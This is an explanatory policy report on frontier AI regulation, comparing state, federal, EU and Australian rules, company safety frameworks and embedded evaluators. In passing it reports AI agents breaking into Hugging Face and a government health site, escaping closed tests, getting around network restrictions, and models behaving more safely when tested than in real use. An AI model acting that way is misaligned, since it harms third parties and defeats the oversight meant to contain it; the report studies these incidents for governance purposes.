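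The words "single incident" also matter. If criminals used a model to steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 people, the losses would total $2 billion, but a court might count the thefts as 100,000 separate incidents. The state laws included the single-incident requirement but the June federal draft did not, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill adopted the states' version.

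### Models still inside the company

A developer's internal use of its own models is the hardest case for any rule about coverage. Product law normally applies once a company offers something for sale. Applying it sooner has drawbacks, because developers train many experimental versions that they soon discard, and requiring full paperwork for each would slow research for little benefit. But an AI agent can attack another company's computers before its developer offers it for sale, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July.

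The EU AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that legal experts therefore doubt the Act applies to the recent escapes of AI agents from closed tests. Such an escape fits neither category well, because the agent ended up in the real world without its developer meaning to test it there.

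Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, called the EU AI Act "product legislation", which relies on concepts such as placing a model on the market. He said that experts had not agreed on how the AI Office could use its powers before a model's release (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

The Commission takes a wider view but has not described it consistently. It told Soares that a provider's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". In October, the Commission was already seeking information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that month that the attacks had raised doubts about the Act's reach. A Commission official then said, in a statement carried by the Italian technology site Punto Informatico,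 that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico says this reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

The two positions may be compatible. If a company eventually sells a model in Europe, the Commission could examine how the company behaved during training and testing. A model that never goes on sale would come under the Act only if it escaped the company's control and acted in Europe. No court has tested either idea.

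Even if the official is right, the Act would apply to an unreleased model only after containment had failed. The AI Office could then investigate the developer's precautions, but its powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model would achieve little if the model had no customers. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a company can simply say it has shut that model down and moved to another. He suggested checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping the commitments they made by signing the EU's AI Code of Practice, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. This would shift attention from the escaped model to the company, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend.

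The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this uncertainty by naming internal use. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment. Large developers would send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. This is much less work than reporting on each experimental version. Emergency orders could also apply to models in internal use. Developers in the lowest tier would have lighter duties. They would have to report critical safety incidents, but would publish a report on a model only when they deployed it to outsiders.

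Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act is much narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have applied to that breach, which began in a structured test and involved an unreleased model. The bill's revenue test creates another gap, because a system released this month earned nothing last year. Unless regulators counted revenue from earlier versions, the bill would not cover a company's newest model just after launch, when outsiders have had the least time to find its flaws.

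## Kinds of rule: disclosure, standards, licences and bans

A frontier AI law can place five kinds of duty on the developers it covers. From the lightest to the strictest, they are:

1. Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.
2. Follow the plan you published.
3. Meet a standard that government sets.
4. Obtain government approval before training or releasing a model.
5. Do not build certain models at all.

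Stricter duties require a regulator to know more. Anyone can check whether a plan is on a company's website, but an official who approves a model has to decide whether it is safe, and scientists don't agree on how to judge that. Most laws and bills combine several duties, so the table gives the strictest one in each.

| Law or bill | Strictest duty | What developers must do | Status in early December 2026 |
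|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Follow your own plan | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Follow your own plan | Much the same, and register with the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Follow your own plan | Much the same, and undergo outside audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
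| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Government standard | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Government standard | Publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
| Australian AI Standards | Government standard | Manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish a framework | Announced on 10 November 2026, no draft law yet |
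| Warner, Schatz and Kim bill | Government access before release | Share new models with the federal government | Introduced in the Senate, not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban | Build no superintelligence, and pause advanced development for now | Introduced in both houses in September 2026 |

The American bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until then, hopes the two parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk next year, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

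### Plans that companies write

Disclosure rules are the easiest to enforce, because the regulator only has to check that a company has published the required document and that it covers the subjects listed in the law. A company can therefore comply with vague statements, such as a promise to run "appropriate" tests before each release.

A developer can sometimes comply with a disclosure rule by having nothing to report. Under the FRONTIER Act, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model, including any assessment of catastrophic risk made under its safety framework. But the U.S. House of Representatives text requires only large developers to have a framework, so a smaller developer that had assessed nothing could truthfully leave that part of the report empty.

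Publication is still useful because researchers and rival companies can compare the plans, and legislators can learn how an unfamiliar industry works before they write stricter rules for it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could black out trade secrets and details of its safeguards from the published version, but it would have to explain each redaction and send the full version to the Commerce Department.

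California goes further with SB 53, which requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. The FRONTIER Act uses the same verbs. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework therefore breaks the law. To prove a violation, the regulator has to know what happened inside the company, such as which tests the staff ran and who approved the release.

The weakness is that the company chooses what to promise. Suppose one developer promises to run a particular filter on any model it releases that can break into a typical office network. Its rival promises only to "take hacking ability into account". If both release such a model without the filter, only the first has broken the law. This kind of duty can therefore discourage companies from making the precise promises that make it enforceable.

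A company can also change its promise. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish a justification. It could publish a weaker framework, release a model under it the next day and give its reasons weeks later. Congress could mostly prevent this by requiring developers to publish their reasons before a change takes effect.

Legislators know about these weaknesses and have tried to pass stricter rules. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the first version of the RAISE Act, then dropped it in a deal with the governor. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state bills with the EU AI Act and company frameworks, found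 that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

New York did add some supervision. The Paypers reports that large developers must register through a state portal by 1 January. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state review their frameworks and will independently evaluate advanced AI systems.

Registration can be mandatory, like a licence, without requiring a company to show that its model is safe. The FRONTIER Act would bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement would give only the company's identity, addresses, main owners and contacts. These details would help officials reach the company in an emergency, but wouldn't let them judge its precautions.

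### Standards that government sets

In September, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups asked Senate leaders for standards written by government. They wrote that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" (ARI, 2026).

A standard can prescribe either a procedure or a result. A procedural standard might require a developer to run a particular set of hacking tests before every release. The regulator then has to know which tests reveal the danger, and a company can train its model to do well on them without making it much safer. Volkswagen cheated on a procedural test by fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. An AI model might also behave more safely in tests than in real use, even if its developer didn't intend it, since some models can already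 distinguish the two.

A standard for results might cap the chance of a mass-casualty accident at one in a million a year. Such a standard is closer to what the public wants from regulation, but nobody can measure that chance for a frontier model.

The EU AI Act sets a standard in broad terms. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the equipment it runs on. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

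The EU's Code of Practice fills in the detail, and companies can show that they comply by following it. Under the Code, a company sets the level of systemic risk it considers acceptable, explains why, and does not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. Even in Europe, then, the company drafts much of the standard it has to meet. But unlike California's regulators, the EU's AI Office can object that the company's precautions do not reduce the risk enough.

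Under the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would review those requirements every year. They must at least address the subjects listed in the bill, such as risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the decision whether to use a model internally, but their strictness would depend heavily on the official. A lenient official could require every framework to contain a threshold for hacking ability and let each company pick the number. A stricter one could try to prescribe the number, though the companies would probably argue in court that Congress had not given the official that power.

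The Office of Rep. Trahan says frameworks would have to conform to the federal minimum requirements, but the clause that obliges developers to write a framework lists what the framework must contain without mentioning those requirements. A court would probably read the two provisions together, though Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence.

For the largest developers, the bill adds a standard for results. A licensed private body would assess whether a developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits, with a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion accident, would pass easily because the expected loss is $2 billion.

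Suppose a $50 million safeguard would halve the chance of the accident. It would prevent $1 billion of expected damage, twenty times its cost, but the model passes the test without it. The more useful a model is, the more dangerous it can be and still pass. A better test would also require any precaution that prevents more harm than it costs.

Courts judge negligence in roughly this way. In September, senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a "duty of care" based on the same idea, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The secretary could also send government auditors to test the products.

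Unlike a list of tests, a duty of care doesn't go out of date, because what is reasonable changes with the technology. But a company may not know what the duty requires until a court rules on it. Copying the rest of the industry is the obvious inexpensive way to comply, though this doesn't improve safety if the whole industry is careless. American courts can hold a company liable even when it follows common practice. In 1932 an appeals court held a tugboat company liable for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tug owners did not supply radios either.

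Other proposals would leave less to the companies. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes keeping company-written frameworks but requiring them to meet federal standards, with government examiners doing most of the checking. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for AI capable of catastrophic harm. Independent auditors would verify that a developer met the standards before it released a model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. If a failed audit stopped the release, developers would in effect need the auditors' approval.

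Australia's plan probably belongs with the government standards, though it is too early to be sure. The government announced it on the same day as the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet defined a frontier AI company or a serious risk, or said what an independent evaluation would involve. If "allow independent evaluation" only means letting evaluators in, a company could comply and still ignore their findings.

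### Showing the government a model first

Some bills would require companies to give the government access to a model before release, but not to get its permission to release it. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, proposed in July, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the bill would not require the government's approval or make a company fix anything the agency found. Under President Trump's June executive order, companies can choose to provide models up to 30 days before release.

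Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, all Democrats, followed this with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which PYMNTS covers in *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. They tried to force a Senate vote on it shortly before the elections. According to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026), the bill would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require companies to share new models with the federal government before releasing them to the public.

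Early access gives officials time to warn hospitals or software makers about a new capability, and evidence to use if they have some other power to intervene. But three weeks is short compared with the eight weeks that the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took. A company could also hand over a model on time, then connect it to new tools a week after release, so the government would have tested a noticeably weaker system than the one the public was using.

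### Approval and the drug model

If the law requires approval, a company cannot release a model until an official agrees, whereas a government with only the power to block a model has to object in time to stop its release. *An FDA for AI?* (Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on their results.

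The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the usual model. A company that wants to try a new drug on people files its plans and can begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. It then runs trials, normally in three phases with more patients in each. It can't sell the drug until the agency agrees that the evidence shows it is safe and effective for its intended use.

Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the FDA's explicit approval before a company could sell a new drug.

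OpenAI's June blueprint resembles the 1938 act but gives the government even less power. The federal testing centre would have to evaluate models before release, but a developer could release a model anyway if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute for Security + Technology points out that the strength of such a requirement depends on the centre's capacity to keep up.

One argument for requiring approval before a model is sold is that the company has to produce the evidence that it is safe, so it will pay for tests it would otherwise skip. If officials instead have to justify blocking a model, they must gather the evidence from outside, knowing far less about the model than the company does. Approval also comes before any damage is done, which matters most for models with open weights because they can't be recalled once released.

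Published criteria and a deadline would also make federal review easier to predict. In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Senate Democrats complained that the administration's review of new models was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

Congress has had a bill of roughly this kind since 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 operations for dangerous behaviour, and developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. PYMNTS describes what seems to be the same bill as barring deployment until developers meet criteria set by a federal programme. If those criteria only require a developer to submit its model and answer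 questions, the bill is closer to Warner's early-access rule than to FDA approval.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug approval, copied simply, would suit frontier AI. They give four reasons.

**The product is hard to define.** A pill stays chemically the same after approval, but companies keep changing a model after release. Approving every change would overwhelm the regulator, but if only major changes needed approval, companies would avoid it by making many small ones.

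**Nobody can put good probabilities on the harms.** Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000. A trial of 3,000 patients has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999^3000) of finding at least one case. The calculation works because the patients in the trial resemble those who will later take the drug. Three thousand harmless answers from a model don't give the same assurance, because an attacker will search for requests that the testers didn't think of.

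A drug mostly endangers the person who takes it, and patients in a trial consent to the risk. A model can hurt people who have never used it, even during testing, as in the Hugging Face breach in July. Approval before release would have come too late to prevent that breach. Regulators could have required approval before training, which would have been early enough, but they would have had no model to examine.

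Many people share the work of building and using an AI system. One company trains the model, another adapts it, a third builds an app and a customer decides what to do with it. A drug regulator, by contrast, deals mainly with one manufacturer.

They leave open the option of approval later. They think governments could learn from lighter kinds of regulation, and that better testing methods could remove some of these difficulties.

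Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues are more sceptical of heavy regulation in general. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), they examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and argued that proposals often fail to match the harm they are meant to prevent and can have conflicting goals. For instance, a licensing rule meant to stop catastrophes might protect the largest companies from competition. They also pointed out that experts had not agreed on the standards and measurements a licensing agency would need, and that it was unclear who in government should do the work.

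Testing has improved since 2024, but this last objection remains serious, as the chemistry and biology results described earlier suggest. An imperfect test may still be useful. If 2 of the next 100 frontier models were dangerous, and the regulator's test caught 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones, it would on average stop 1.6 dangerous models and delay 9.8 safe ones, or about six false alarms for each dangerous model stopped.

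If each false alarm costs $200 million, false alarms cost about $1.2 billion for every dangerous model the regulator stops. That is worth it if each dangerous model had a 5% chance of causing a $100 billion accident, because stopping one would save $5 billion on average. If the chance was 0.5%, stopping one would save $500 million on average, which is less than the false alarms cost. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown, which is a large part of why people disagree about approval.

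Approval limited to conditions that an inspector can check directly seems feasible now, though approving everything a general-purpose model might do looks premature. For example, before a company runs thousands of agents in a hacking test, an inspector could verify that the agents can't reach the internet. Drug regulators similarly review a company's plans before the first human trial, as well as its results afterwards. A permit for dangerous tests would apply at the stage where the Hugging Face breach began, but it would not prove a model safe.

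### Bans

To enforce a ban, a regulator must be able to recognise what it prohibits, preferably before anyone finishes building it. This is difficult with superintelligence, which usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything.

In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), their summary covered systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", as well as systems able to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government. This is broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence because it includes systems that only match people.

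The bill they introduced is more specific. Crowell & Moring list among its criteria the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. These criteria are better because someone can test for them. But OpenAI's agents got into secured systems without authorisation in July, and nobody calls them superintelligent. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the ban might cover models that companies already have. If a system had to meet all of them, a developer could avoid the ban by making its model fail one, perhaps by giving an extremely capable model a reliable off switch.

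A ban on release alone would also miss internal use, which is one reason to restrict development too, as the sponsors proposed.

The bill would also ban advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a similar bill, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs more capable AI, until federal safeguards are in place. Such a ban gives companies a strong reason to support the new agency, but it also gives opponents of AI a reason to delay the agency, because the ban continues until Congress acts.

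Supporters of a ban argue that if a system could permanently escape human control, even one wrong approval would be unacceptable, and no existing test could show that the chance of escape was low enough. An honest regulator would have to refuse every application, so they think Congress might as well ban such systems by law. This is a serious argument, but it depends on how likely such an escape is and whether other countries would stop as well. If they didn't, an American ban could leave the most dangerous research to governments and companies that American officials can't inspect.

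Governments have agreed on bans more easily when they could detect violations. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground, partly because the superpowers could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a ban on detectable tests would be a limit on training compute, because very large training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. Such a limit would be much easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence, though it would share the weaknesses of any compute threshold.

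## What companies do themselves: safety frameworks and voluntary agreements

Companies were writing safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, two years before California passed SB 53. A voluntary framework is self-regulation because the company writes the rules, decides whether it has followed them and faces no legal penalty if it hasn't. Under co-regulation, government sets the aim and the penalty while private parties write or check the detailed rules. SB 53 moved large developers' frameworks from self-regulation to co-regulation by making them binding.

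Some companies now keep separate documents for legal compliance and for their voluntary commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Its older *Preparedness Framework* describes the company's own approach, which OpenAI says goes beyond current law in places. Keeping the two separate gives a company a reason to put its boldest promises in the voluntary document, where it can drop them with less legal risk.

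### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a typical example. OpenAI published the current structure in April 2025 and announced a rewrite in August 2026. It has four steps:

1. **Capability threshold.** OpenAI defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, for each kind of risk it tracks. In hacking, a model reaches High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
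2. **Test.** Staff run automated tests and, where these are inconclusive, ask experts to examine the model more closely.
3. **Required safeguard.** OpenAI does not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it must have safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model.
4. **Decision.** A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's top leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

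OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed in August that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. Because of the rule for Critical models, the company had to think about protecting Astra during development.

The third and fourth steps are the weak points because "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold, and the leaders who can reject the advisory group's recommendation are also responsible for the company's revenue. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes a last resort that many frameworks share, a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

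### Do companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The team turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits who can access its model weights, and searched for evidence that each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

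The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, did worst with 13%. Companies scored only 17% on average for protecting model weights, and eleven of them scored zero. (The paper also prints an average of 22.9% for weight security, but only 17% fits its company scores.)

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without saying so. The clearest example is the security of model weights, since publishing the details could help a thief. Some high scores also mean little. Companies that made no AI-generated audio or images, for example, got full marks for labelling them. The study can't show whether the promises changed anything, because it has no measure of what the companies would have done without them.

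The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this nonprofit industry association in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice and helps members share information about risks. Its members averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership might encourage good practice, but the commitments also fitted the members best, since several of the other companies barely develop models of their own.

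To measure how much the companies had promised, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers describe the benchmark as aspirational, so the low scores partly reflect how young the field is. But a company that adopted the best provision in the 12 frameworks for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could promise more.

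All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. In many frameworks, the company said that it "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, so no outsider can hold it to taking that step.

Stelling and colleagues scored written frameworks, so a careful company with a brief one would do badly. The results also depend on the criteria. Meta scored 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, while a broader assessment by AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The paper also discloses that SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

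The paper's most worrying example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The final framework, published the following month, left the thresholds out. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. Six other companies, including Mistral, had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework but had not done so by the time of the paper.

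### The dropped pledge and the pauses of 2026

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy or store a model that had passed a danger threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. In February 2026, version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026) replaced it, built around a published safety roadmap and risk reports that outsiders can review. It dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

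The change has a reasonable defence. If Anthropic stopped alone while less careful companies continued, the world might be no safer, and a pledge that a company would abandon under pressure gives false comfort. But a company is most tempted to skip safeguards when a rival is close behind, and that is when the public most needs protection. A promise that applies only when the company has a comfortable lead, when pausing is easiest, does not cover that situation.

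Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless held back some work later in the year. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks over the summer, according to Axios. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them got around network restrictions. That halt lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. OpenAI also shelved the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

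These decisions matter because no frontier AI law required them, and withholding a finished product costs a company sales. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow its releases. One of these is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though the company describes full safety cases as an aspiration. The new monitoring also adds computing overhead, which Constantin (2026) puts at about 20% in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

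Still, the pauses mostly came after something had already gone wrong, and each company chose when to resume. Eleven days is also short compared with the months by which one company may lead another. Anthropic paused six months after it had withdrawn its pledge. Written promises seem to be a weak guide to what a company will do, since it may break a promise or act without one.

### The White House Accord

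On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control. A company would:

- monitor its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack into other systems;
- empower an internal team to check that this monitoring works;
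- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the one-page text is not legally enforceable and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended without signing.

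Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, aimed at the right companies and open to public verification. The accord does fairly well on the second point, since most of its signatories build frontier models, but worse on the other two. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither establishes a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes publishing their findings. Six companies could therefore each hire a different auditor to run a different test, and the public could not compare the results.

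### Evaluators inside the companies

Under Amodei's September plan, outside evaluators would work permanently inside each company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it follows its stated safety practices, according to The Indian Express. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would admit such evaluators too.

Anthropic has come closer to this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto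 METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three access tiers, where evaluators work on narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. A six-person Apollo team will spend four months inside OpenAI testing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will assess the quality of the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says this work supports its commitments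 under the White House Accord.

These projects are useful but fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi makes the more basic criticism that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's plan.

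The publication terms matter as much as the access. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but they wouldn't know that it concerned a skipped test.

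OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships, which is plausible for a first attempt. But Reuters reported in October that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Both companies also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to accept weak terms.

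### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is the clearest working example of co-regulation for frontier models. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand participants commented, including developers, academics and civil society groups. The experts published the Code in July 2025, and the Commission and the member states then approved it as an adequate way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

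The Act binds companies whether or not they sign the Code, so it still applies to Meta, which refused. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the AI Office safety frameworks that meet the Code's criteria. A company that doesn't sign must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission also considers commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

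The Code's main advantage over the White House Accord is that a company that abandons the Code still has to satisfy a regulator, whereas abandoning the accord risks embarrassment.

However, co-regulation doesn't solve the problem of checking companies' claims. In November, three nonprofits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rely on what companies report about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

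### When restraint survives competition

A company can easily keep a promise that also serves its own interests. OpenAI has good commercial reasons to stop its agents from attacking other companies, whatever its rivals do. Restraint is harder when it mostly benefits the public and means losing a lead over rivals.

Even then, companies might restrain each other if they can detect cheating quickly. Suppose two companies agree to slow down, and each is $200 million a quarter better off than in an all-out race. One of them could cheat and gain an extra $300 million a quarter until its rival noticed and began racing too. If the rival noticed after one quarter, the cheater would gain $300 million but then lose $200 million every quarter, leaving it worse off within two more quarters. If the rival took two years to notice, the cheater would gain $2.4 billion, which would take three years of losses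 to cancel out.

This is a good argument for embedded evaluators, because they shorten how long cheating can stay hidden. Amodei similarly says that voluntary standards will work better if outsiders can verify them. But the argument assumes that the companies expect to compete for years. A company that thought it could win the race outright within twelve months would care little about losing its rival's cooperation afterwards. The agreement would also weaken if a company outside it caught up. DeepSeek, for instance, neither made the Seoul commitments nor published a framework, according to Stelling and colleagues.

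Some frameworks allow for this by judging risk relative to competitors. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, though it must say so publicly and check that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. One such exception is understandable, but if every company has one, a single careless release could allow all of them to lower their standards. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

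A company that already pays for precautions has a reason to want binding rules. If OpenAI's monitoring uses 20% more computing power, a rival that skips it can use that computing power for training instead. A law requiring every company to monitor its models would remove that advantage at little extra cost to OpenAI. OpenAI would gain from such a law even if it cared nothing about safety, so its support is weak evidence that the rule is strict enough. Legislators would learn more by asking which of its current practices the company would have to change.

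## Private auditors under government licence

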